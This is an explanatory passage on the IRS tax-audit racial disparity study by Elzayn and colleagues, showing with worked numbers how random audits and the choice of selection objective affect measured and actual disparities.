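The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does most audits because it suspects an error in the return, but it also audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used both kinds of audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

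An invented example shows why the random audits matter. A tax authority audits 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, where each group has 10,000 people, and finds errors in half of the audited returns in each group. Its records therefore contain 150 errors from A and 50 from B. These error counts are consistent with group A making three times as many errors, but also with both groups making equally many and the authority auditing more people in A.

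If the authority then audits 500 randomly chosen people from each group and finds 50 incorrect returns in each sample, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent in both groups. Each group has about 1,000 incorrect returns, of which the ordinary audits caught 15 per cent in A but only 5 per cent in B. The Dutch cities and Huskey and Wynn had no comparable sample to separate a group's behaviour from the attention it received.

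As with insurance claims, random selection does not correct the auditors' mistakes. If they miss complicated tax evasion by business owners, the estimates for groups with many business owners will be too low. An auditor's finding is still an expert label, though it rests on a fuller examination than a suspicion does.

Elzayn and colleagues also used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which claimants of the credit to audit. Selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Black taxpayers' audit rates tended to rise when the simulation selected returns to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax.

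These objectives can select different people even when every label is correct. Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 40 per cent chance of a $10,000 error. A system designed to avoid fruitless audits will choose the first return, although its expected error is $450, compared with $4,000 for the second. A search restricted to wrongly claimed credits can also miss the second return if its error is in business income.

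There is good evidence that the chosen objective contributed to the disparity in the tax audits. The evidence is weaker for the IRS's own selection software, because the researchers compared models they built themselves. An insurer could cause similar harm with accurate labels if it rewarded its SIU for the share of investigations that end in a refusal.
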